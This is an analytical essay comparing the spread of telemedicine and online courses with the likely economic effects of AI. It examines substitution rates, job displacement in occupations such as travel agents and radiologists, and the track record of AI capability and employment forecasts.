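Online teaching faced fewer legal obstacles than telemedicine before 2020. Students at accredited colleges could already get federal aid for online courses, so the emergency approvals mattered mainly to colleges that had never taught online. The biggest change was that lecturers had to teach online for at least a term, including those who would never have volunteered.

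### Reading the peak and the level after it

In both sectors use shot up, fell part of the way back and settled above its old level. One way to express this is the fraction of the jump that lasted:

(settled level − level before) / (peak − level before)

| Measure | Before | Peak | Settled | Fraction that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare outpatient visits by telehealth | 0.1% | 41.0% | About 6% | About a seventh |
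| Medicare patients using telehealth in a year | Under 1% | 48% | 23% | About half |
| Students with at least one online course | 37% | 74.1% | 54.8% | About half |

Telemedicine looks as durable as online study when both are measured by users, but much less durable when it is measured by visits. These fractions come from two sectors and a single shock, so they can't be used as a general retention rate. But they show that a forecaster who assumes half of peak activity will last can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

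The peak is a poor guide to how much people would use a technology if only the rules against it were removed. Patients in April 2020 were often choosing between a telephone call and no appointment. Fear of infection also played a part, though its effect is hard to measure. ASPE found that telehealth use in large cities did not closely follow local COVID-19 hospital admissions. In San Francisco, 60.2% of Medicare primary care visits were by telehealth, with 3.7 admissions per thousand patients. In New York, the figures were 56.5% and 59.5. But admissions are a weak measure of fear, because people in San Francisco could be afraid of an outbreak that hadn't reached them, and the city had closed early.

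Local differences in readiness probably mattered as well. A study reported by AJMC (2026) sorted American regions by telemedicine uptake. In the top fifth, telemedicine's share of visits rose from 0.26% in 2019 to 40.7% in 2020, while in the bottom fifth it rose from 0.24% to 2.5%. Sorting regions by the outcome guarantees some gap, but this one is very large for regions that started at nearly the same level and had the same federal waivers.

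The level at which use settled is a better guide than the peak, but it also depends on how the shock happened. In 2020 clinics and colleges bought cameras and software, rebuilt courses and trained their staff because they had no alternative. Having already paid for this, they can offer one more video appointment or repeat an online course cheaply. In Paul David's account of electrification, factories kept their old equipment because they had already paid for it. After 2020 the same reasoning favoured the new technology, because clinics and colleges had already paid for that. Even patients who faced fewer of Medicare's restrictions hardly used telemedicine before 2020, so waiving the same rules in an ordinary year would probably have produced a slower rise in use, and perhaps a lower settled level.

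## From use of a technology to loss of jobs

By the mid-2020s, more than half of American college students took an online course and nearly a quarter of Medicare patients used telemedicine each year. Yet the country had more doctors than in 2010 and more college teachers than in 2012. A widely used technology doesn't eliminate jobs if it adds to the old service instead of replacing it, or if the new service takes as many hours of skilled work as the old one. Even when a service becomes cheaper to produce, a lower price may attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed.

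Suppose a technology lets each worker produce g times as much and the price falls in proportion. The elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Customers then buy g^ε times as much as before, and the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

If each worker becomes twice as productive (g = 2), the outcome depends entirely on ε:

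| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Quantity sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% more | 29% fewer |
| 1 | Twice as much | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | 41% more |

The formula assumes that customers get the whole saving, which is often untrue at hospitals and universities. For a video appointment, g is close to 1, so the formula gives almost no change in doctors' jobs. For a recorded lecture, g is very large, but lecturing is only one part of teaching.

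### Whether video visits replace or add

Insurers and governments have looked more closely than anyone else at whether remote visits replace other visits, because they pay for any extra ones. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed laws will cost, has said that the effect of wider Medicare coverage of telemedicine is hard to predict. According to the Benton Institute's *CBO Responds to Questions About Telemedicine*, the office thinks the effect depends mainly on what Medicare pays for a remote visit and whether that visit replaces another one.

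Early evidence suggested that most remote visits did not replace in-person visits. *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2017) uses the insurance claims of over 300,000 patients from 2011 to 2013 to study visits for coughs, colds and other acute respiratory illnesses to companies offering a doctor by telephone or video. It found that 12% of these visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new use. Without the service, most of the new users would presumably have stayed at home and got better.

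A consultation cost about $79, compared with $146 for an office visit, according to The Transmitter's *Virtual doctor visits may not reduce healthcare spending*. The insurer saves money only if more than 79/146, or 54%, of consultations replace office visits. If 12% do, each consultation adds about $61 to spending. Medicare has paid the same for both kinds of visit since 2020, so it breaks even only if every remote visit replaces an office visit, unless remote visits also prevent more expensive care.

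Other pre-pandemic studies reached widely different results. *The Current State of Telehealth Evidence* (2018), a review in *Health Affairs*, cites estimates that such services replaced in-person care from 12% to 85% of the time. *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption* found that these consultations raised total use of primary care, especially soon after the first one. Some patients apparently needed a second appointment for the same problem.

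Evidence from after 2020 mostly suggests that telehealth replaced in-person visits rather than adding to the total. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase for specialties* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan study of Medicare claims from 60.5 million patients, compared specialties that had taken up telehealth to very different degrees. In mental health care, 43.8% of visits were remote, compared with only 5.3% in the comparison group of eye doctors, orthopaedic surgeons and similar specialists. If telehealth mainly added visits, mental health visits should have grown relative to that group. Instead, visits fell by 14% in the comparison group, 17% in primary care and other specialties with moderate telehealth use, and 18% in mental health.

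The study leaves out the half of Medicare patients in private plans, and mental health patients who pay their therapist directly, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn't driven up total visits* (2026). If therapists left Medicare in large numbers, some of the decline only reflects a change in who pays. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work, some of it by Medicare's own advisers, that found more total visits in areas or health systems with high telehealth use.

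*Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) compared regions instead of specialties, following 3.04 million adults with public or private insurance. Visits fell by 2.4% and spending by 0.5% in the fifth of regions that took up telemedicine most in 2020, relative to the fifth that took it up least. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the 95% interval for visits runs from an 8.1% fall to a 3.6% rise. Telemedicine made up about a tenth of all visits in the study, so if most of it had been added to in-person care instead of replacing it, visits in the high-use regions would probably have risen by more than 3.6% relative to the low-use regions. The spending interval, from −13.1% to +13.9%, is too wide to show whether telemedicine raised or lowered spending.

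### The telemedicine association's 74%

The American Telemedicine Association, which represents the industry, has published a much more precise figure. Baker (2025), in *Multi-System Analysis*, collected data from large health systems that belong to the association and concluded that 74% of virtual visits, not patients, replaced other care. Baker compares this with a CBO assumption of 30 to 50%, while the association's press release about the study, *Nine Health Systems Show Telehealth Replaces, Not Adds, Medicare Visits*, gives the assumption as 30%. If 30% of telehealth visits replaced other care, 70 of every 100 would be visits that Medicare would not otherwise have paid for, compared with 26 if the share were 74%.

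Baker calculates the substitution rate as

1 − (change in total visits ÷ virtual visits added)

Total visits rose by 0.25 per patient between 2019 and 2023. If 74% of the added virtual visits replaced in-person visits, the other 26% account for this rise, so the systems added about 0.96 virtual visits per patient (0.25/0.26).

This calculation assumes that visits would have stayed at their 2019 level without telehealth. That is doubtful, because Lee and colleagues found that visits fell by 14% even in specialties that hardly used telehealth. If visits would otherwise have fallen by half a visit per patient, telehealth would have added 0.75 visits per patient, not 0.25, and the substitution rate would be 22%. Baker acknowledges that the analysis has no matched comparison group and can't establish cause. The rates for single health systems range from 30% to 320%, and weighting the report's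 four groups of systems by size gives about 83%, not 74%.

The association wants Congress to make Medicare's telehealth coverage permanent, and its members earn money from the visits. A lower official cost estimate would make such a law easier to pass. Baker says the report doesn't advocate any policy, but it is addressed to federal analysts and suggests that they have overestimated the cost. The contrast with 30% may also be out of date. Lobbyists told Inside Health Policy that the CBO's estimate for a two-year extension, about $2.4 billion, was lower than its earlier ones, which they took as a sign that the CBO now counts more telehealth as substitution.

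Much of the difference between Ashwood and colleagues' 12% and the later results is probably due to who supplied the visits. The companies in the 2017 study had their own doctors on call for anyone with a sore throat. After 2020, most remote visits were with the patient's usual clinic, where doctors already had full schedules and a video appointment took a slot another patient could have used. Lee and colleagues suggest that this limit on capacity is one reason totals didn't rise. Neither pattern threatens doctors' jobs, and additional visits create more work for them.

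### An online degree that added students

Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science mostly reached people who would not otherwise have studied. It cost less than a sixth of the $45,000 that students from other states paid for the same degree on campus. Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019) found in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* that the two programmes drew almost entirely separate groups of applicants. The average campus applicant was a 24-year-old from abroad who had recently finished college, and the average online applicant was a 34-year-old American with a job.

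The comparison of applicants on either side of the admission cut-off is valid because the cut-off was accidental. An admissions officer read the first round of applications in order of undergraduate grades and stopped after finding about 500 people to admit immediately. That put the cut-off at a grade average of 3.26, which no applicant could have known in advance. Applicants just above it were about 20 percentage points more likely to enrol in the programme. The degree took hardly any students from other programmes, and a later survey of applicants found no sign that it had replaced informal training such as MOOCs.

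Goodman and colleagues estimated that the programme would add at least 725 American graduates a year to a national total of about 11,000, an increase of about 7%. The programme needed far less teaching labour per student than a campus degree, but nearly all of that labour was additional. A professor received $20,000 to create a course and $10,000 each time it ran, and each teaching assistant looked after about 50 students. Joyner counts 149,808 course enrolments up to summer 2021, which would have needed around 3,000 one-term assistant posts at that ratio, though many of the posts went to students on the degree itself.

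This result comes from one famous university and from working adults in a field with high salaries. An undergraduate who takes one course in eight online is in a different position, because the online course usually replaces a classroom section at the same college, and often the same lecturer teaches it.

### Doctors and college teachers since 2010

The latest official figures come from *Physicians and Surgeons* and *Postsecondary Teachers*, two pages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook. The earlier figures come from older editions.

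| Occupation | Earlier | 2025 | Change | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | About 691,000 (2010) | 862,800 | +25% | +4% |
| College teachers | About 1,268,000 (2012) | 1,378,200 | +9% | +7% |

The table starts in 2012 for college teachers because the handbook's 2010 figure, about 1.76 million, covered a wider set of jobs, including graduate assistants. Comparing it directly with the 2025 figure would wrongly suggest that employment had collapsed.

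These numbers rule out mass displacement, because employment in college teaching grew even though total enrolment fell by about a million and the share of students taking an online course doubled. Anyone who predicted in 2012 that a few star lecturers would replace most of the others was wrong by a wide margin.

The numbers can't show what employment would have been without the technology. Medical schools and hospital training posts largely determine how many doctors there are, so a fall in demand would affect pay or waiting times long before it affected the number of jobs. The totals also hide changes within each profession. Health and nursing teachers account for about two thirds of the growth projected for college teachers, while the number of history and English teachers is not expected to grow. Some lecturers in those subjects may have lost their jobs because of online courses or because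 students shifted towards health degrees.

### Travel agents

Travel agents are the standard example of this kind of forecast coming true. In the late 1990s, commentators often listed them among the middlemen the internet would cut out. The federal survey of employers counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and about 65,000 in 2012, a fall of nearly half. The number then stayed near that level until the pandemic.

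Online booking met every condition for displacing travel agents. A website did the whole job for a simple trip, and the customer did the typing that the agent used to do. Buyers needed no licence or insurer's approval. Airlines had a strong reason to sell directly. They began cutting agents' commissions in 1995 and ended the basic commission in 2002. Americans flew much more in 2019 than in 2000, but the additional travellers also booked online, so growth in demand did little to preserve agents' jobs. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the 2008 recession probably made the fall in jobs steeper. The agents who remained increasingly sold cruises, complicated holidays and business travel, which are harder to book well on a website.

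Airline and railway ticket agents did similar work and had a similar decline. Their employment fell 35.9% from 1999 to 2009 and 20.5% from 2008 to 2018, according to a 2022 study by Michael Handel for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau had projected 8.1% growth for the second period, although websites had already been selling tickets for over ten years. Technologists can predict displacement too early, but official forecasters can also be too slow to see it.

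### Radiologists and foreign competition

In the early 2000s, radiologists seemed about to lose their jobs to doctors abroad. Hospitals were already sending scans over the internet, and newspapers reported that doctors in India were reading American images for a fraction of the pay. The economist Alan Blinder argued in 2006 that rich countries could lose any service that could be delivered electronically with little loss of quality, and radiology became a favourite example.

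Radiologists could read scans from anywhere, but the rules kept the work with American doctors. A doctor generally needs American hospital training to get a state licence, and Medicare does not pay for readings done outside the country. Frank Levy and Ari Goelman of MIT looked for overseas reading of American scans in 2005 and found very little. Most of the overseas readers were American-licensed radiologists in places such as Sydney, who worked during their daytime to cover the American night. They sent a preliminary report, and a radiologist at the hospital signed the final one in the morning. According to American Medical Association counts that Handel reproduces, the number of radiologists treating patients in the United States rose from 30,998 in 2003 to 36,610 in 2013.

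### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The same year, an article in a leading radiology journal warned that the specialty might disappear within a few years. Both forecast periods have now ended.

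Demand for radiologists has grown instead. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, about 1,200, and had trouble filling vacancies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put radiologists' median pay at $420,860 in May 2025, the third highest of the 17 kinds of doctor it lists, and projects 3% more jobs by 2035. Its count of 28,700 radiologists in 2025 is well below the medical association's 37,068 for 2019, but the two organisations count differently, so the gap is not evidence that the number of radiologists fell.

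Hinton was at least partly right about what the software could do. Handel cites many studies in which software matched or beat doctors at interpreting images. But radiologists also choose which scan a patient needs, perform procedures, and discuss results with patients and other doctors. One study found that they spent only about a third of their time reading images. Ageing patients and cheaper scanning also meant more images to read, so faster reading could shorten the queue without reducing the number of radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad, because he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

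Following the advice would have done harm. A radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a programme that closed to new trainees in 2016 would have produced no new radiologists from 2021, when hospitals were running short of them. Wrong forecasts of displacement are especially harmful in professions with long training, and a 35% chance of displacement would hardly have justified closing the programmes.

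### Handel's check of jobs called at risk

Because a few famous cases can support almost any conclusion, Handel collected 27 occupations that widely read books and papers on automation had named as vulnerable to robots and AI, and compared their employment from 1999 onwards with the bureau's projections. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for American employment as a whole. Employment in the ten occupations that earlier computers had affected little, including truck drivers, cleaners and translators, grew by 13.9%.

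The bureau's projection for the whole group, 7.8%, was almost exactly right, but its projections for single occupations were often far off:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Reporters and journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
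| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |

Few of the large falls in employment had much to do with AI. The bureau's researchers attribute the loss of telemarketing jobs to caller ID and rules against unwanted calls, and the loss of programming jobs mostly to offshoring. Newspapers lost readers and advertisers to the internet. Machine translation improved greatly over the decade, but the number of translators grew by half because businesses needed more translation.

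Of the 26 occupations with figures for the decade, four (15%) shrank by a quarter or more. Handel calculates that the rate of such falls among all occupations was also about 15% for 1999 to 2018. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures cover different periods, and because large occupations, which make up most of the list, shrink this fast less often than small ones. Still, knowing that an expert had named an occupation as at risk seems to have been little help in predicting whether it would shrink sharply within a decade.

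Handel's comparison is too harsh on the best-known estimate in this literature, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. He treats it as a forecast that 47% of American jobs would disappear in about 20 years, but Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs technology could automate, not how many would disappear. Many other readers made the same mistake. Several of the works that Handel checked also appeared in the 2010s, so part of his test period had passed before they were published.

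### Measured effects of AI on jobs

Handel's data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The strongest evidence of job losses since then concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than jobs where they use it to learn or to check their work.

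The comparison controls for anything that affected all of a firm's workers equally, such as a fall in its sales, but it can't fully exclude shocks that hit junior programmers harder. Possible examples are technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. The decline also began when few firms were using AI much, so at least its early part probably had other causes.

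Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini found a similar result in 2025 using data on about 285,000 American firms. Firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI later employed fewer junior workers than other firms, mostly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. Those firms may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

Studies of whole occupations or economies have found much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including teachers, journalists and programmers, to official records of pay and hours. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, and two years after ChatGPT's release the researchers could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a percent or two. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33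 months after that release than in the same period after office computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI models, reported in early 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically in exposed occupations, though they saw tentative signs that young people were finding jobs in them more slowly.

The Danish result is less reassuring than it looks. If AI saves workers 3% of their time and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the formula at the start of this section gives

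1.03^(0.5 − 1) ≈ 0.985

or 1.5% fewer jobs. A loss that small is close to the limit of what the study could detect. Most of these studies also use data that end by 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The two sets of findings can both be right, because firms usually shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave. If newcomers make up 5% of an occupation each year and firms cut their intake by a fifth, the occupation loses only 1% of its jobs a year. That loss could easily go undetected in a survey of the whole labour market, even though young people looking for a first job would notice the fall in hiring at once.

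## Whether the comparison with AI holds

People who doubt forecasts about AI often point to earlier technologies that disappointed. With online courses and telemedicine as the examples, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Confident forecasts that MOOCs and telemedicine would transform their industries failed.
2. They failed because of adoption lags, bottlenecks and institutional frictions.
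3. AI faces the same obstacles.
4. So AI will change the economy more slowly than people forecast.

Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion is too broad. People forecast what AI will be able to do, how much customers will pay for it and how many jobs it will eliminate, and they can underestimate one of these while overestimating another.

### The choice of cases

Most of the confident forecasts did fail, though half of American college students did eventually take an online course, at least six years late. The bigger problem is that people cite MOOCs and telemedicine because the forecasts about them are famous for failing. If someone collects only failed forecasts, then

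P(forecast failed | case chosen) = 1

whatever share of all technology forecasts fail. Such a collection can show how forecasts go wrong, but it contains no information about how often they do. Many of the forecasters also had something to sell. Thrun and Koller had founded the companies whose success they predicted, so their mistakes say little about forecasters with no stake in the outcome.

A forecaster who chose cases more fairly would still face what statisticians and philosophers call the reference-class problem. Estimating a probability from past cases requires deciding which cases count, and any new case belongs to many classes with different records. A smoker who runs marathons, for example, belongs to two groups with very different life expectancies. AI is a digital service, as MOOCs were. It also does work that people are paid for, as travel websites did, and it is a broad technology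 with uses across the economy, like the tractor on farms. Only 4% of American farms had a tractor in 1920, but mechanisation eventually raised the country's GDP by 8%, according to Autopoesis' *Machina Economica III*.

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| MOOCs | Few people finished, and existing colleges absorbed the format | Almost no displacement |
| Telemedicine | Settled at about 6% of primary care visits while the number of doctors grew | Routine use without job losses |
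| Online travel booking | The number of travel agents fell by nearly half in 12 years | Fast displacement |
| Tractors | Rare for decades, then enormous effects | A long wait, then a transformation |
| Occupations that experts had called at risk from automation | About 15% shrank by a quarter or more in a decade, as in the whole economy | About as much job loss as usual |

The last class is the least biased, because Handel took the occupations from books and papers before looking at their employment. However, most of its data come from before generative AI. Forecasts about AI itself would be a closer match, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found too few with known outcomes to judge anyone's calibration in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

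*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, uses Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. But radiology is only one occupation, and growing demand for scans protected it.

AI resembles each reference class in some ways, so no calculation can pick the right one. A forecaster does better to ask which features decided the outcome in each past case and whether the new case shares them. Travel agents, for example, are a good guide to occupations where AI can do the whole job for the customer and no licence is required. This approach works only if the forecaster correctly identifies why the earlier technologies succeeded or failed.

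### A weak product or a slow institution

The failures may be due to weak products rather than to lags and frictions that slowed institutions in accepting good ones. Thrun admitted that Udacity's courses were weak, and when Colorado State offered cheap credit for one of them, nobody accepted.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that blaming slow diffusion is "cope", a comforting excuse for models that can't do the work. He notes that companies hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell who is good and a bad choice is expensive. In his view, an AI with the abilities of a skilled employee would be much easier to take on. It could read the company's messages and files in minutes and learn from its other copies, and a company that had tested one copy would know what it was getting with the next. Patel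 concludes that if companies aren't taking on AI systems as they take on staff, the systems must lack the necessary abilities.

Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that, but other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and every job includes many small judgements like this. People learn them from a few corrections, while a model needs separate training for each. Patel thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

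He also borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, so an equally able AI should too. The example works for software engineers but badly for doctors, because even a brilliant foreign surgeon has to wait for an American licence.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for slow diffusion. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects, but over decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, adoption by users, and the wider changes in firms and laws that let a technology spread.

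One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, the medical records company. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would be known too late for a useful prediction. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test such tools slowly.

Patel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that test scores overstate what AI can do in a real job. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, which mostly tests the knowledge that language models are best at recalling. But Patel thinks companies would adopt AI very quickly once it had the necessary abilities. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept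 advancing fast, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising.

Cases where the same product is used differently can help separate the two explanations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described one in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that a start-up adopts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months earlier than a large food company, which has to get approval from its legal and security staff, justify the spending to its managers and roll the product out to thousands of developers. Missing capability can't explain this lag, since both companies get the same product, but the lag is much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Amodei's account needs some discounting, since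 anyone selling a product would rather blame slow sales on the customers' procedures.

The same comparison for telemedicine shows that both causes mattered. Frictions largely explain why video appointments caught on so late, while the limits of the product do more to explain why their share settled so much higher in psychiatry than in other specialties. For MOOCs, the evidence points mostly to a weak product.

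A bottleneck is a missing capability, so blaming the failures on lags, bottlenecks and frictions combines Patel's explanation with the one he rejects. The distinction between the two explanations matters for AI because its developers are working on most of the things their models can't yet do, whereas a better camera will never let a telemedicine doctor feel a lump.

Patel could call unreliability a missing capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor could call it a reason for slow diffusion. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, tries to measure the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do dependably. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that the three researchers suggest developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that gets 95% of purchases right can clearly buy things, but it would get 50 of every 1,000 wrong, and a company that can't tell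 which 50 has to check all 1,000.

### Where AI differs from MOOCs and telemedicine

MOOC students and telemedicine patients depended on colleges and insurers, but an office worker can paste a report into a chatbot without asking anyone. That probably helped generative AI spread so quickly.

But individual use may not change an organisation much. Fortune (2025) argues that technologies stall when uncertainty and liability fall on individuals, and that uses of AI remain pilots until an institution takes responsibility for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of American doctors. A majority told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included using software to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law and professional codes gave the other doctors good reason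 to be careful.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, objects that they choose measures that make adoption look slow, such as the share of working hours spent using AI instead of the share of people who use it. But for questions about jobs, hours are the better measure. The reply's stronger point is that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one.

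AI is also far more general than a recorded lecture or a video link. One model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract, so developers no longer need to build a separate system for each task. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for translation and games, but not for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could only collect road experience as fast as safety allowed. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* adds that people need special skills to get the most out of a general-purpose technology, and that these skills spread more slowly than the technology.

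The speed of improvement is a clearer difference. MOOC completion rates fell as the format aged, while AI models have been completing longer and longer software tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and Sarma and colleagues report that the length AI could complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over five years that is

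2^(60/7) ≈ 380

times longer. Tasks in a test are easier to define than most paid work, and the benefits in practice have sometimes lagged. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better than the ones in that trial, but the result is still a warning against relying on users' own estimates of the time they save.

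AI may also be able to remove some obstacles to its own use, which no MOOC could do. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that very capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Adoption is slow partly because it requires ordinary work, such as rewriting old software, preparing documents for a security review or training staff. AI can already do much of this work, but Amodei told Patel that somebody still has to ask it to.

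Other obstacles are human decisions. A company could use AI to write its application to Utah's prescribing pilot, but doctors would still have to review the first few hundred prescriptions, and patients would still have to trust the service. The investment firm Citadel Securities, in a piece discussed in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), similarly warned against assuming that because AI can speed up its own improvement, the economy will adopt it at the same accelerating pace.

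AI therefore faces the same obstacles in some work but few of them in the rest. A doctor who uses AI has a licence to protect and can be sued, so telemedicine is a fairly good guide to AI in medicine. Someone who uses AI to plan a holiday or write an advertisement faces almost none of these obstacles.

### The record of recent AI forecasts

The history of MOOCs and telemedicine is not a good guide to AI forecasts in general, because most recent ones were too cautious rather than too optimistic. The most useful review is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI. It compares 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were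 slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

| Kind | What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
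| Capability | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Capability | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic together, at an annual rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
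| Revenue | The largest AI company, at an annual rate | $38 billion in September 2026 (the scenario *AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Adoption | Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Jobs and output | Large effects on employment or GDP | None yet (most forecasters, including Todd) | None yet |

The capability forecasts were the least accurate. Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that when test scores follow an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can hide rapid improvement. Christensen and Horn had to assume a ceiling for their curve, whereas a test's maximum score is known.

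Revenue also beat expectations, though it is weaker evidence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that the companies deliberately publish low projections so that they can beat them, which would make outside forecasts based on those projections too low as well. Still, Patel himself proposed revenue as a measure of how useful AI is. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies earned about four orders of magnitude less than the world's knowledge workers, whose wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year. If those wages are $20 trillion, revenue of $100 billion makes the gap 200-fold, a little over two orders of magnitude. He expected the models to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, and they now look likely to get there sooner, so by this measure AI is becoming useful faster than he expected.

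The adoption forecast was closer and the jobs forecast was right, so the errors shrink from capability to job displacement. AI solved a famous open problem about 28 years before the median researcher expected, but revenue passed the superforecasters' figure only about five months early, and adoption was 1.4 times the forecast. The comparison is rough because the forecasts covered very different lengths of time. The panel that Todd joined began forecasting in 2025, so it was predicting adoption at the end of that year only months ahead.

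Todd's review has other limits. It covers one short period in which a single trend drove most of the results, so the misses are far from independent. Todd was also more bullish than most forecasters and partly scored his own predictions. The review may also have come too early. Someone reviewing MOOC forecasts in 2014 would have seen registrations still climbing steeply and might have concluded that the enthusiasts were right. The comparison with MOOCs is limited, though, because registering for a MOOC was free and AI companies' customers are paying large sums.

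Prominent sceptics haven't been more reliable. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by Luu, examines the record of Zitron, one of the most widely cited sceptics. In November 2024 he called Meta a dying company that had turned to AI because it no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu also found in 2022 that famous futurists were mostly wrong, so Luu has no general bias towards optimists.

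### Low forecasts of capability and high forecasts of displacement

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. So even a very good record of predicting the technology is little reason to trust a forecaster's predictions about its effects.

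People also mistake forecasts of capability for forecasts of displacement. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and among many of its customers, but that people had misunderstood him as saying that 90% of software engineers would no longer be needed. He described several milestones in between: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and then does all of today's tasks, which still leaves engineers free to take on new ones. He expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% only after that. Judged by the number of programmers' jobs, the original forecast would have looked wrong, although it was roughly right about code at the companies he had in mind.

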